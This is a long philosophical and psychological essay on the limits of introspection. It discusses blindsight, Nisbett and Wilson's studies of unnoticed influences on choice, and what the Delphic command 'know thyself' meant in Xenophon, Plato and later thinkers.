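# The limits of introspection and the call to know oneself

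## Introspection, mental processes and what makes them subconscious

Introspection is the ability to learn what one is thinking, feeling or wanting by attending to one's own mind. Philosophers, and later psychologists, have argued for nearly four centuries over how much it can reveal. It seems that people can usually say what is on their minds but often cannot say how it got there.

George Miller, one of the founders of cognitive psychology, wrote in 1962 that what appears in consciousness is "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking". *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) retells his example: people asked for their mother's maiden name answer at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they usually say something like "it just came to me". They remember the name and answer honestly, but they are not aware of the search that produced it.

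The name, as the person thinks it, is a mental content, meaning something a person is thinking, feeling, perceiving or intending at a given moment. The mental process is the series of steps that led from the question to the name. The cause of the response is whatever started those steps, in this case the question. A person can know any of these without knowing the others. In Miller's example, the person knows the content and the cause but not the process. A man who has been snappish all evening may know that he is irritated but not that a bad night's sleep is the cause. If he keeps a diary for a month, he may discover the cause, but he still won't have observed the process by which lost sleep leads to bad temper. So the complaint that people do not know their own minds can mean several things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

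### What counts as introspection

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), no simple definition of introspection is widely accepted, but nearly all philosophers accept some version of three minimal conditions. Introspection aims at knowledge of mental states or processes, not the outside world. It yields knowledge only of one's own mind. It concerns what is happening in the mind now or happened a moment ago.

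The time limit excludes much of what everyday English calls introspection, such as a woman thinking over why she ended a relationship last month, or whether she is as kind to her children as she believes. By the philosophers' standard she is mostly not introspecting, because she has to rely on memory and on general beliefs about herself. If she thought about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, today she can introspect at most a vivid memory of doing so. Most philosophers would also deny that she can directly introspect her character traits.

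Many philosophers add further conditions on introspection, such as that the knowledge must come directly, without relying on evidence about the outside world, that it must detect a state that was already there, and that it must take some special effort of reflection. Each of these conditions has opponents. If someone says silently to herself, "I am now saying something silently to myself," she is right, and she knows it in a way no one else could. But she has not detected a state that was already there, because saying the sentence made it true.

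Inferring one's mental state from one's behaviour does not count as introspection, because introspection must be a method that works only for oneself. A person can learn that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror, or that she likes Thai food by noticing how often she drives across town to get it, but a friend who observed her could learn these things in the same way.

Introspection and inference about oneself can feel alike. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares people judging their own minds to a chess expert who seems simply to see that a move is strong, but is relying on a great deal of theory without noticing it. If she is right, an answer about oneself that arrives instantly need not have come from introspection. But Gopnik grants that people can draw some conclusions about their own state while sitting still and silent, with no behaviour to go on. That is a good reason to think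 people have some way of knowing their own minds besides observing their own behaviour, though it gives little indication of how much they can learn that way.

### Privileged access is not infallibility

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the advantage people seem to have in knowing their own minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as being in a better position than anyone else to acquire such knowledge. This is slightly too loose, because it includes an advantage that comes only from observing oneself more often. Gilbert Ryle held in 1949 that self-knowledge differs from knowledge of others at most in degree, because each person is always present to observe their own behaviour. On his view, a companion who was present often enough could know a person's mind as well as that person does. A stricter definition limits privileged access to a way of knowing one's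 own mind that an equally informed outsider lacks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) distinguishes the claim that knowledge of one's own mind is especially secure from the claim that people get it by a method only they can use. The two claims are usually made together, but the second could be true without the first, since a private method might also be a poor one.

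Infallibility is a much stronger claim. A person is infallible about a mental state if she cannot be mistaken about being in it, and omniscient about it if being in it is enough for her to know that she is. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample to both, in which Kate trusts her mother. Her therapist, whose judgment she respects, tells her that she does not, and she believes him. She now wrongly thinks that she distrusts her mother and does not know that she trusts her.

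A defender of infallibility can reply that Kate took her belief from the therapist without introspecting, and that only beliefs that come from introspection are infallible. René Descartes made a similarly restricted claim that people can perceive their sensations, emotions and appetites clearly if they judge no more than their inner awareness contains, though he called this "a very difficult rule to observe". Some philosophers reject even the restricted claim because they think that where error is impossible, there is no real judgment and so nothing to be right about.

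People can have privileged access to their own minds whichever way that argument goes. A man at a window can tell better than his sister on the telephone whether it is raining, even though he might mistake a garden sprinkler for a shower. *The nature and reach of privileged access* also points out that a person can have this access to many facts about their mental life but lack it for facts about which unconscious states they are in.

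### What makes a process subconscious

A subconscious process is a mental process that affects what a person thinks or does even though the person cannot report its steps. Psychologists usually call this "unconscious", but they also use that word in other ways. In *New Look 3* (1992), the psychologist Anthony Greenwald distinguished between "unconscious" meaning outside a person's attention and "unconscious" meaning beyond what the person can validly report.

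The talk at the next table in a crowded restaurant is unconscious in the sense of being unattended. A diner who is ignoring it may still notice her own name, so she must be analysing some of the words. She can become conscious of the rest just by listening. The analysis of unattended speech seems fairly shallow. In a 1988 experiment, Kidd and Greenwald played people the same nine-digit sequence ten times on a channel they were not attending to, and found no trace of it when they later tested the listeners' memory.

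Attention is not always enough to make a stimulus conscious. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) call a stimulus preconscious if a person could see it but happens not to, and subliminal if it is too weak to be seen even with focused attention. Subliminal stimuli can still have effects. Kihlstrom (2018), in *The Unconscious*, describes experiments in which a word such as "doctor", hidden by a mask, influenced how people then responded to "nurse". People would have seen the masked word if it had been shown for longer or more clearly.

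Kihlstrom keeps the phrase "unconscious in the strict sense" for processes that people cannot become aware of under any circumstances, and that researchers can know only by inference from how people perform. One of his examples is skilled reading. However hard a reader looks at a page, she is aware only of the words, not of the rules by which she recognises them. Early visual processing and the detection of speech sounds are other standard examples. In the Stroop task, people have to name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they find it very hard when the word "yellow" appears in green because they cannot stop themselves reading it. The interference is evidence that they read the word against their intention, and an onlooker with a stopwatch can detect it as easily as they can. Kihlstrom had suggested in 1987, as quoted in Kaufman (2011), that such procedures become hidden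 through routine practice, or perhaps are innate.

A process that introspection cannot observe can be called "opaque". It may still be knowable by other means. Psychologists, for example, have learned a fair amount about how people read by methods other than asking them.

Sigmund Freud gave a different reason why something might stay out of consciousness. In *The Ego and the Id* (1923), he distinguished latent ideas, which can become conscious, from repressed ones, which cannot do so without further work because a force holds them back. The analyst meets that force as the patient's resistance. Freud had already argued in *A note on the unconscious in psycho-analysis* (1912) that an unconscious idea may be strong and may be active in a neurosis, so ideas do not stay repressed because they are faint. A person could therefore be aware of a repressed memory, and would be, but for a motive. The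 rules for recognising speech sounds are different, because people are unaware of them without needing a motive.

Freud thought that the success of analysis in removing resistance made his theory irrefutable. But according to Greenwald, two waves of experimental research, one starting in the late 1940s and another in 1974, failed to produce widely accepted evidence for psychoanalytic interpretations of unconscious influence. The unconscious cognition that laboratories did establish seems "intellectually much simpler" than the kind Freud proposed. Motives may still lead people to deceive themselves, but self-deception isn't needed to explain most of what people can't introspect on in ordinary perception, memory and speech.

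### Blindsight

In Miller's example the person at least has the name. In blindsight even the content seems to be missing.

Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex, where most visual signals enter the cortex. Patients say they see nothing in the affected part of their visual field, yet they do far better than chance when an experimenter makes them guess what is there. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips reviews the two best-known cases. DB reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field but could tell X's from O's there. GY, injured in a traffic accident at age eight, says he has lost all vision to his right, but in some conditions he identifies the direction of a moving stimulus on that side almost without error. Most researchers conclude that visual content can guide a deliberate choice without being conscious at all.

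Phillips thinks they are wrong. His argument draws on signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such judgments. On every trial the visual system produces some amount of sensory response, and because of noise the amount varies even when there is no stimulus. Sensitivity is the distance between the average response with a stimulus and the average without one, in units of their shared standard deviation:

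d′ = (mean with stimulus − mean without stimulus) / standard deviation

A person asked "did you see anything?" says yes only if their internal response passes a criterion, and people with the same sensitivity can set that criterion at different levels. A very cautious person with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 might set it three standard deviations above the no-stimulus average. If the responses follow normal curves, this person will say yes on only about 7% of the trials that contain a stimulus. If they are instead asked which of two intervals contained the stimulus, they pick the interval with the stronger response, so their caution has no effect and they are correct about 86% of the time. Reluctance to say yes can therefore look like sight without awareness. Phillips proposes that blindsight patients do have conscious vision on the damaged side, but that it is so degraded and so unlike normal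 seeing that they do not acknowledge it.

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply to Phillips with an experiment that Persaud and colleagues ran on GY in 2011. The experimenters weakened the stimuli on his good side until he discriminated equally well on both sides. He then reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so general timidity probably doesn't explain the difference, though his high bets tracked his accuracy less well on that side. Phillips could respond that GY applies a separate, stricter criterion to experiences that hardly seem visual to him. Michel and Lau find this ad hoc, because normal observers have limited ability to use different criteria for different locations. They concede that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli,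 especially fast-moving, high-contrast ones.

The dispute is still open, so blindsight is weaker evidence of unconscious content than textbooks suggest. The gap between what GY can do and what he reports is much better established. If the orthodox view is right, "I see nothing" is an accurate report and the content never became conscious. If Phillips is right, the patient had an experience but did not report it, which is a failure of introspective report in someone with every reason to be sincere. On either view, an investigator who only asked GY what he saw would have missed most of what his visual system was doing.

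### From Descartes to the cognitive psychologists

In 1641 Descartes defined thought as everything within us of which we are immediately aware, which makes unconscious thought a contradiction in terms. The doctrine that a person has access to everything in their own mind is called self-transparency. The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that an infant in the womb has the power of thought but is not aware of it. Descartes replied that the infant is aware of its thoughts and merely fails to remember them, an answer that is hard to refute or support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Seventeenth-Century Theories of Consciousness* (2010) describes this exchange and the most important early dissent, by Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who distinguished perceiving something from being aware of perceiving it. He argued that someone on the shore who hears the roar of the sea must be registering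 the sound of each wave, although no single wave would be noticeable alone. Similarly, people who live beside a mill stop noticing the noise even though it still reaches their ears. Leibniz inferred these minute perceptions from their combined effect rather than claiming to observe them by introspection, much as later psychologists would infer hidden processes from performance.

In the nineteenth century the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that unconscious inferences determine what people consciously perceive. Freud added motive and conflict to the idea of the unconscious, which Kihlstrom notes was already old when Freud was born. William James warned that the idea could turn psychology into "a tumbling-ground for whimsies". The behaviourists then excluded both consciousness and the unconscious from psychology, until linguists and cognitive psychologists reintroduced hidden processes.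 Noam Chomsky argued that speakers rely on grammatical structures which they cannot introspect. Miller's remark about results and processes dates from 1962. Ulric Neisser wrote in 1967 that the products of perception's constructive processes appear in consciousness but the processes themselves never do, and in 1975 George Mandler extended the claim to emotional appraisal and the control of action. Nisbett and Wilson observed that none of these three psychologists cited data on judgment or choice; the research behind their claims concerned perception and memory. They remarked that it would be absurd to ask someone how far converging parallel lines had influenced a judgment of depth. People do readily explain why they took a job or like a friend, and Nisbett and Wilson set out to show that these explanations do not come from observing the process either.

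## What "know thyself" meant at Delphi and in Socrates

The command to know oneself is about two thousand years older than Descartes's doctrine that people have direct access to their own minds. If people cannot observe how they judge and choose, whether they can still follow the command depends on what sort of knowledge the Greeks meant. The Greeks used the maxim in several ways, and looking inward would have been of little help with most of them.

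*Gnōthi seauton*, "know yourself", appeared on the temple of Apollo at Delphi by the fifth century BC, along with "nothing too much" and "give a pledge and trouble is at hand". Tradition credited these sayings to the Seven Sages, a group of sixth-century philosophers and statesmen, though the sayings were probably already common proverbs. The best evidence for what the maxim meant is how early writers used it.

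### The meanings of the maxim

At first the maxim mostly meant "know your limits" or "know your place". In *Prometheus Bound*, a play from before 424 BC traditionally attributed to Aeschylus, Zeus has had Prometheus chained to a rock. Oceanus visits and advises him to know himself and adopt new habits, because the gods have a new ruler. Prometheus needs to accept that Zeus is stronger than he is, and doesn't seem to need any information about his own mind. Some scholars dispute this reading of the play, but the same sense is clear in Xenophon's history of Greece, the *Hellenica*. After the democrats of Athens overthrew the Thirty Tyrants in 403 BC, their leader Thrasybulus advised the losing side to know themselves by considering what grounds they had for arrogance, and asked whether they were more just, braver or more intelligent than other people. Nobody could answer that by introspection,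 because the answer also depends on what other people are like. Five centuries later the Roman poet Juvenal still used the maxim this way, writing that people should know their own measure even when they buy fish, and not long for a mullet when they can only afford a gudgeon.

A closely related meaning is "know what you can do". In Xenophon's *Memorabilia* (4.2), Socrates asks Euthydemus, a young man proud of his library, whether he noticed the inscription at Delphi. Euthydemus says he gave it little thought because he assumed he already knew himself. Socrates replies that a man who knows only his own name does not know himself. Someone buying a horse doesn't think he knows it until he has found out whether it is obedient or stubborn, strong or weak, fast or slow, and a person should likewise find out what he is fit for. Socrates says that people who know their powers avoid failure by attempting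 what they can do and leaving the rest alone. In another of Xenophon's works, King Croesus of Lydia blames his defeat on having ignored the oracle's advice to know himself. He had thought he was a match for Cyrus of Persia, and learned that he wasn't only by fighting him and losing.

Plato's *Apology* (21–22) does not quote the maxim, but it describes how an oracle from Delphi led Socrates to consider how well people know their own ignorance. His friend Chaerephon asked whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess answered that no one was. Socrates, who did not think himself wise, looked for a counterexample by questioning people with a reputation for wisdom. He found that a politician thought he knew something worthwhile when he did not, and concluded that he was slightly wiser than the politician because he did not think he knew what he didn't know. The craftsmen did know their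 crafts, but they thought this also made them wise about the most important matters. When he asked poets what their poems meant, almost any bystander could explain the poems better than their author, and he decided that poets compose by a natural gift and by inspiration, as seers do. The poets are an early example of people who could produce something they could not explain, though Socrates asked them what the poems meant, not how they had written them.

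The earliest known use of the maxim to mean knowledge of one's soul is in Plato's *Phaedrus* (229e–230a). Phaedrus asks whether Socrates believes a local myth, and Socrates says he has no time for such questions until he knows himself. He wants to find out whether he is a beast more complicated and furious than the monster Typhon, or a gentler and simpler creature. *Alcibiades I*, a dialogue that may or may not be by Plato, argues that the self is the soul. Whoever uses a thing is different from the thing used, as a shoemaker is different from his knife. A person uses his whole body, so he is not his body. Nor is he body and soul together, since he rules the body and the body does not share in that ruling. He must therefore be his soul, so to obey the inscription he has to know his soul.

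Once self-knowledge meant knowledge of the soul, and so of character, the maxim also came to mean "know your faults". The physician Galen used it in this sense in the second century AD, in *On the Diagnosis and Cure of the Soul's Passions*. He had noticed that the people who go wrong most often are the least aware of it. He explained that they trust their own assessment of themselves and ignore what others think, whereas those who let other people say what they are like make few mistakes. Galen was relying on his impressions of people he knew, but he clearly claimed that others judge us more accurately than we judge ourselves.

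### Knowledge of knowledge in the *Charmides*

Plato's *Charmides* asks whether self-knowledge is possible and what use it would be. Its subject is temperance (*sōphrosynē*), a virtue that combines self-control with good sense. Socrates discusses it with Charmides, a much-admired youth, and his guardian Critias, who later became one of the Thirty Tyrants.

Critias defines temperance as doing good things. Socrates objects that a doctor may do good by treating a patient without knowing whether the treatment will help. By Critias's definition, the doctor would be temperate without knowing it. Critias would rather give up his earlier claims than say that a man who is ignorant of himself can be temperate, so he proposes that temperance is knowing oneself. He reads the Delphic inscription as the god's greeting to visitors, "be temperate", in place of the ordinary human greeting, "be joyful".

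Socrates asks what this knowledge is about. Medicine is about health and arithmetic is about odd and even numbers, so each has a subject other than itself. In *Charmides, or On Temperance* (Tsouna, 2022), a translation of the dialogue, Critias answers that temperance alone "is a science of both itself and the other sciences". The two men agree that it must also be a science of the lack of science, and that it has no other subject. Critias has moved from a person who knows himself to knowledge that is about itself, and these may not be the same. *Perceptual Self-Consciousness and the Third Offering to the Savior* points out that a knower may be more than the knowledge he has.

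Socrates first asks whether there could be such a science (167c–169a):

1. Critias's science is knowledge of knowledge and of ignorance, and of nothing else.
2. Other powers of the mind do not seem to work like this. No sight sees itself and other sights but no colour, and no hearing hears itself and other hearings but no sound. Nor does anyone have a desire only for desires, a fear only of fears or a belief only about beliefs.
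3. Quantities that stood in such a relation to themselves would be contradictory. Anything greater than itself would also be smaller than itself, and anything double itself would be half itself.
4. A power directed at itself must have the quality that the power responds to. Sight could see itself only if sight had a colour, and hearing could hear itself only if hearing made a sound.
5. So a self-directed power is impossible among quantities and hard to believe in among the senses, and Critias's science would be a very strange thing if it existed.

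Socrates stops short of concluding that it does not exist. Some people, he says, may find it credible that motion moves itself or that heat burns itself, and it would take "some great man" to work out which things can act on themselves. He therefore grants that Critias's science is possible and asks what a person could do with it (170a–171c):

1. Each science is the science it is because of its subject. Medicine is the science of health and disease.
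2. The only subject of Critias's science is knowledge, so it does not cover health, harmony or building.
3. People know what is healthy by medicine and how to build by the art of building.
4. Someone who has only Critias's science can therefore tell that he or another person knows something, but not what they know.
5. To test whether a man is a doctor, one must examine whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether his treatments are right. This takes knowledge of medicine.
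6. So a temperate person cannot tell a real doctor from an impostor unless he is a doctor himself.

The Greek words for "that" and "what" in the fourth step, *hoti* and *ho ti*, differ in modern printing only by a space. Socrates allows that Critias's science might still be of modest use, by helping a person learn other subjects more easily and test other people better in the subjects he has learned. But he doubts that even the full power to tell experts from impostors would be enough to make people happy. In a city that had it, only real doctors, pilots and generals would practise, and people would be healthier and safer at sea and in war. Happiness, though, depends on knowledge of good and evil, which is another science. The conversation ends without a definition of temperance, and Charmides says he has no idea whether he has it.

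### Where the argument succeeds and fails

The comparison with quantities is probably the weakest step. W. R. M. Lamb, who translated Plato's *Charmides* (1927), noted that Greek uses the genitive after both "greater than" and "knowledge of", and that Socrates draws a false analogy between the two. Nothing can be greater than itself, but that is no reason to think there cannot be knowledge of knowledge.

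In the examples of fear and belief, Socrates is asking about a fear only of fear and a belief *only* about beliefs, with no further content. The beliefs people often have about their own beliefs are therefore not counterexamples. A nervous flyer may dread the fear he will feel on the plane, but that fear is about crashing. Tsouna, in the *Introduction* to her commentary on the dialogue, argues that the second half of the *Charmides* directly refutes only Critias's "science of science". If so, the argument does not apply to ordinary self-knowledge. A woman who knows that she believes it will rain knows what she believes as well as that she believes something.

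Many commentators read the examples of sight, fear and the rest as an inductive argument against Critias. *Perceptual Self-Consciousness* denies that they are an argument against him and takes them as a reason to investigate further. Critias had complained earlier that Socrates kept looking for likenesses between temperance and the other sciences where there were none. He could have repeated the complaint if Socrates were now using such likenesses as proof, but he does not. But Socrates introduces the examples by predicting that Critias will come to think the thing impossible, which sounds like more than an invitation to investigate further.

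It is also hard to think of a real case in which someone knows that he knows something without knowing what. *Perceptual Self-Consciousness* suggests, as an example, knowledge that a person cannot recall at the moment. A man may be sure that he knows an actor's name but be unable to remember it. But he still knows that it is a name and whose name it is, which is more than Critias's science would tell him. And if he never remembered the name, he would have to admit that perhaps he did not know it.

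The argument about the doctor is stronger, but it also has a gap. Patients with no medical training judge doctors by whether the people they treat get better. One recovery could be luck, but a long record is fairly good evidence, and an outsider could collect it. Socrates could reply that this shows only that the doctor is good at something, and that judging his reasons for a treatment still requires medical knowledge. The argument is awkward for Socrates, who in the *Apology* tests other people's claims to wisdom about how to live while denying that he has any. He could at least show that their claims contradicted one another, which does not require the same expertise.

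According to a summary of the debate on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, knowledge of one's own knowledge seems most clearly possible when it leaves out what one knows, but most useful when it includes it. This seems to be the most lasting difficulty in the dialogue. A woman who wonders whether she knows how to treat a burn will learn more by going over the treatment than by examining her own mind, which will not reveal whether she has the treatment wrong. Thomas Tuozzo is more hopeful. He reads the dialogue as a single, deliberately incomplete argument that readers are meant to carry to a positive conclusion themselves.

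### The eye and the friend as mirrors

In *Alcibiades I* (132c–133c), Socrates asks what people would do if the inscription at Delphi had read "see thyself". An eye cannot see itself directly, but it can see its reflection in a mirror or in the pupil of another eye, which is the part that sees. Similarly, a soul that wants to know itself must look at a soul, especially the part where wisdom occurs. Socrates adds that this part resembles the divine, and that someone who grasped everything divine would have the best grasp of himself.

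Some commentators conclude that people come to know themselves only through other people. This reading explains why Socrates talks about two eyes, when a bronze mirror would have been enough for seeing one's face. It also suits the setting, since Socrates is showing the younger Alcibiades what he lacks. Other commentators conclude that people know themselves through God. Some versions of the text say that God is the best mirror for the soul, but those lines are probably a later insertion. The theological reading doesn't depend on them, because the undisputed text compares wisdom with the divine. This reading also explains why Socrates tells the soul to look at only one part of another soul. The two readings may be compatible if the wisdom a person sees in a friend is the divine thing he is looking for. On either reading, he learns what a soul is like at its best, which would not explain why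 he lost his temper on a particular morning.

The *Magna Moralia*, a work on ethics traditionally credited to Aristotle, uses a mirror for a more everyday purpose. People often blame others for faults they have themselves, so it must be difficult to know oneself. Just as we look in a mirror to see our own face, we can learn what we are like by looking at a friend, because a friend is "another I". This may mean that a friend resembles us, so that we notice in him the stinginess or vanity we overlook in ourselves. On that reading, the method works only if the friend really is similar. Galen's advice to let others say what one is like requires judges who are honest, but they need not be similar to oneself.

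### Did Socrates mean introspection?

The best evidence that Socrates asked people to introspect comes from early in the *Charmides*. He tells Charmides that temperance, if he has it, must give him some awareness of itself, from which he can form a belief about what it is (158e–159a). When Charmides' first definition fails, Socrates asks him to try again and look into himself (160d), which sounds very much like a request to introspect. Tsouna follows the manuscripts and translates the phrase as "turn away (from other things) to look into yourself", whereas the editor John Burnet printed a verb that means only "look into".

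Charmides first reports that temperance seems to be a kind of quietness, then that it seems to be a sense of shame. He has just blushed at a question about his own virtue, so he may well be right about what he finds in himself. But Socrates rejects both answers as definitions without asking him to look again. He points out that reading, writing and boxing are better done quickly than quietly, and he quotes Homer's line that shame is no good companion for a man in need. Socrates uses introspection to start the discussion and argument to test whether the answers are true. After the second failure, Charmides gives up looking inward and offers a definition he has heard from someone else.

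The *Phaedrus* passage about Typhon can also sound introspective. Scholars disagree about whether Socrates wants to know his own individual soul or what it is to be human. The classicist Charles Griswold notes that even if Socrates means only himself, he asks the question by comparing himself with other creatures, so the answer must place him in a larger context. If so, Socrates would have to know about more than his own mind.

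Christopher Moore, in *Socrates and Self-Knowledge* (2015), argues that Socratic self-knowledge is "neither a wholly introspective nor a completely isolated pursuit". In his view, it involves more than attending to one's beliefs or recognising one's ignorance, because a person who tries to know himself is also making himself into someone whom knowledge can guide towards a good life. In his review of the book, Alan Pichanick highlights Moore's suggestion that the self "may need to be completed, not just found". If so, a young man who says he values honesty and later lies may have reported his state of mind correctly but not yet become the person he described. Moore also notes how little present-day philosophers of self-knowledge engage with Socrates. None of the thirteen articles in a 2011 collection on the subject mentions him.

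The texts as a whole seem to favour Moore, at least on the point that introspection was only part of knowing oneself. Socrates mostly wanted people to know their abilities, their ignorance and their character. These are lasting facts about a person, so they mostly fall outside introspection in the philosophers' sense. Evidence that people cannot observe their own mental processes is therefore not enough to show that they cannot know themselves in Socrates' sense, though that inability may make the task harder.

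### From motives to the unconscious

Later writers gave the maxim meanings that depend much more on what people can find in their own minds. Thomas Hobbes took it to mean, in 1651, that people who observe their own thoughts and passions, and how they behave under their influence, will understand what moves others. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1797 that it commands people to know their own hearts, including the motives behind their actions, so that they can bring their will into line with their duty. On this reading, someone who is mistaken about his motives has failed to follow the maxim, however well he knows his abilities and his place. G. W. F. Hegel objected that the maxim was about mind in general, not the foibles of particular people.

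Psychoanalysts went further and took the maxim as a call to understand the unconscious mind. Freud quoted it only once, in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Life* (1901), but in later decades his followers made it a watchword. They asked people to know the very things Freud thought repression kept from them, so introspection was not enough and people needed an analyst. One school, object relations theory, holds that relationships with other people are central to forming the ego, so knowing oneself depends on knowing others, much as in the first reading of *Alcibiades I*. But even a completely successful analysis would recover only what some motive had kept hidden, so the patient would learn nothing about how she reads or speaks.

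## The argument that people do not observe their own mental processes

By the mid-1970s, social psychologists had found that their experiments could change what people did, apparently by changing what they thought, but that the participants did not remember having those thoughts. In one experiment from 1966, volunteers took a series of electric shocks of increasing strength. The experimenters first gave some of them a placebo and said it would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. They expected these volunteers to blame the pill for symptoms caused by the shocks, and so tolerate stronger ones. These volunteers did take four times as much current as those who could blame only the shocks, but only 3 of the 12 said in interviews that they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. A typical volunteer said that he used to build radios as a boy and had perhaps got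 used to shocks. When the experimenters explained their theory, volunteers typically replied that many people probably did think that way, but that they themselves had not.

Nisbett and Wilson collected many cases like this one. They thought that the volunteers could not observe their own reasoning. Smith and Miller, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), noticed that this made the theory being tested harder to refute, because if people cannot report such reasoning, their failure to report it is no evidence against the theory. But Nisbett and Wilson's point does not depend on the theory. Something about the pill made the difference, whatever mental process was involved, and hardly any of the volunteers mentioned the pill.

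Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. An experiment shows that a stimulus changed people's responses.
2. The people deny or overlook its influence.
3. Outsiders who have only heard the situation described give the same explanations as the people who were in it.
4. So both groups are relying on causal theories, which are general beliefs about what sort of thing causes what sort of response. The people in the experiment are not observing their own mental processes, even when their explanations are right.

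### Influences that people missed

The oldest of the main experiments is Norman Maier's, from 1931. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered laboratory and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People soon found the easy solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and Maier kept telling them to do it a different way. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one of the cords moving as he walked past. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. When Maier asked how they had thought of it, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees.

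After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of Maier's subjects said that his hint had helped. Maier also gave some people a decoy hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help anyone solve the problem. Everyone who saw the decoy before the real hint credited the decoy and denied that the real hint had played any part. If they credited the decoy because it seemed more plausible, the subjects who correctly named the real hint may also have relied on plausibility rather than introspection.

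Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words, so they ran small studies of their own on more ordinary judgments. They tried to make sure that participants knew about both the stimulus and their own response, and that most of the situations gave participants no reason to protect their pride. In one study, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. A student who had learned "ocean–moon" should be more likely to answer "Tide" when an experimenter asked him to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs raised the average frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when they explained their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent,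 that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters specifically asked about the pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably had an effect.

In the best-known study, researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 shoppers which was of the best quality. The right-most pair was chosen almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought the interviewer was mad. In a second study, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also showed a preference for the right. The researchers had been testing whether the smell of the garments affected people's choices, which it did not, and discovered the effect of position by accident.

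The stockings were identical, so no shopper could have been right that hers were better made. It is less clear that shoppers were wrong to deny that position affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may carry over the habit of shopping around and so hold off choosing garments they see early. A shopper who did this may have known that she chose the last pair she looked at, without thinking of this as an effect of where the pair lay on the table.

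In another study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students in both groups strongly denied that their liking for him had influenced these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Their claim about his mannerisms is perhaps excusable, since a man who is acting coldly may well move differently. But his face and accent were essentially the same in both films, so they cannot explain why one group liked him so much less.

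### Influences that people imagined

People also reported influences that the experimenters could not detect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some students read the original passage, while others read versions that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby herself, or both. Leaving out a description changed the average rating of emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. But 86% of those who had read about the crib said that the description had increased the impact. Students who saw the missing descriptions only afterwards made similar predictions about their effect.

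In a similar study, 90 students watched a documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall outside and others with the projector out of focus. Neither distraction detectably affected their ratings of the film. Of the students who heard the saw, 55% said that it had lowered at least one of their ratings, compared with 27% of those who saw the blurred picture. Most of the blurred group were therefore right that the distraction had not affected them. Nisbett and Wilson call this the only reasonably good accuracy they found in these studies.

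These cases are weaker evidence than the stocking study. Asking people how a passage affected them seems to imply that it did, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may have been responding to that implication. A description can also move a reader even though the story would have been just as moving without it. Someone who has just read about a drowned child may already be about as upset as a short extract can make her. If so, "the crib upset me" could be true even though removing the description of the crib makes no difference to her rating.

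Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose most of these situations because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the studies cannot show how often people are wrong in everyday life. They also admit that most of the stimuli they expected to have an effect had none, and that many they expected to have no effect did have one. Their predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. This is a problem for the view that psychologists understand people better than people understand themselves, but it fits Nisbett and Wilson's argument, because the psychologists were also relying on general beliefs about what influences people. They could, however, compare groups. Wilson and Nisbett published four experiments of this kind in 1978 and concluded that research based on people's reports about the causes of their responses may reveal little about the real causes.

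### Where the explanations come from

If people did not get their explanations by observing themselves, they must have got them somewhere else. To explain where, Nisbett and Wilson start from Bibb Latané and John Darley's finding that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Latané and Darley asked their subjects about this in every way they could think of, and the subjects always said that the other people had made no difference. They then described the experiments to people who had not taken part, who agreed that the presence of others would make no difference to anyone. The participants had been in the room when someone seemed to need help, but their account of the bystanders' influence was no better than the outsiders'.

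According to Nisbett and Wilson, both groups answer by asking themselves whether the stimulus is a plausible cause of the response. Their beliefs may come from explicit rules, such as stopping at a red light, from assumptions common in their culture, or from having noticed that two things go together. If they have no suitable belief, they look for a resemblance between the stimulus and the response. So a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly dislikes was there. He can check this more easily than an outsider can, but he has not observed the guests causing his enjoyment.

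These beliefs are often true, and so are the explanations people base on them. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it was something like the order in which they looked at things. They discuss studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists said how much weight they gave to different kinds of information. These experts were partly right, but they had been taught what weight to give, and could perhaps have said the same before seeing any cases. Wrong beliefs can last a long time because people rarely get a chance to test them. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some stress in his life, and if he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can decide that he was exhausted.

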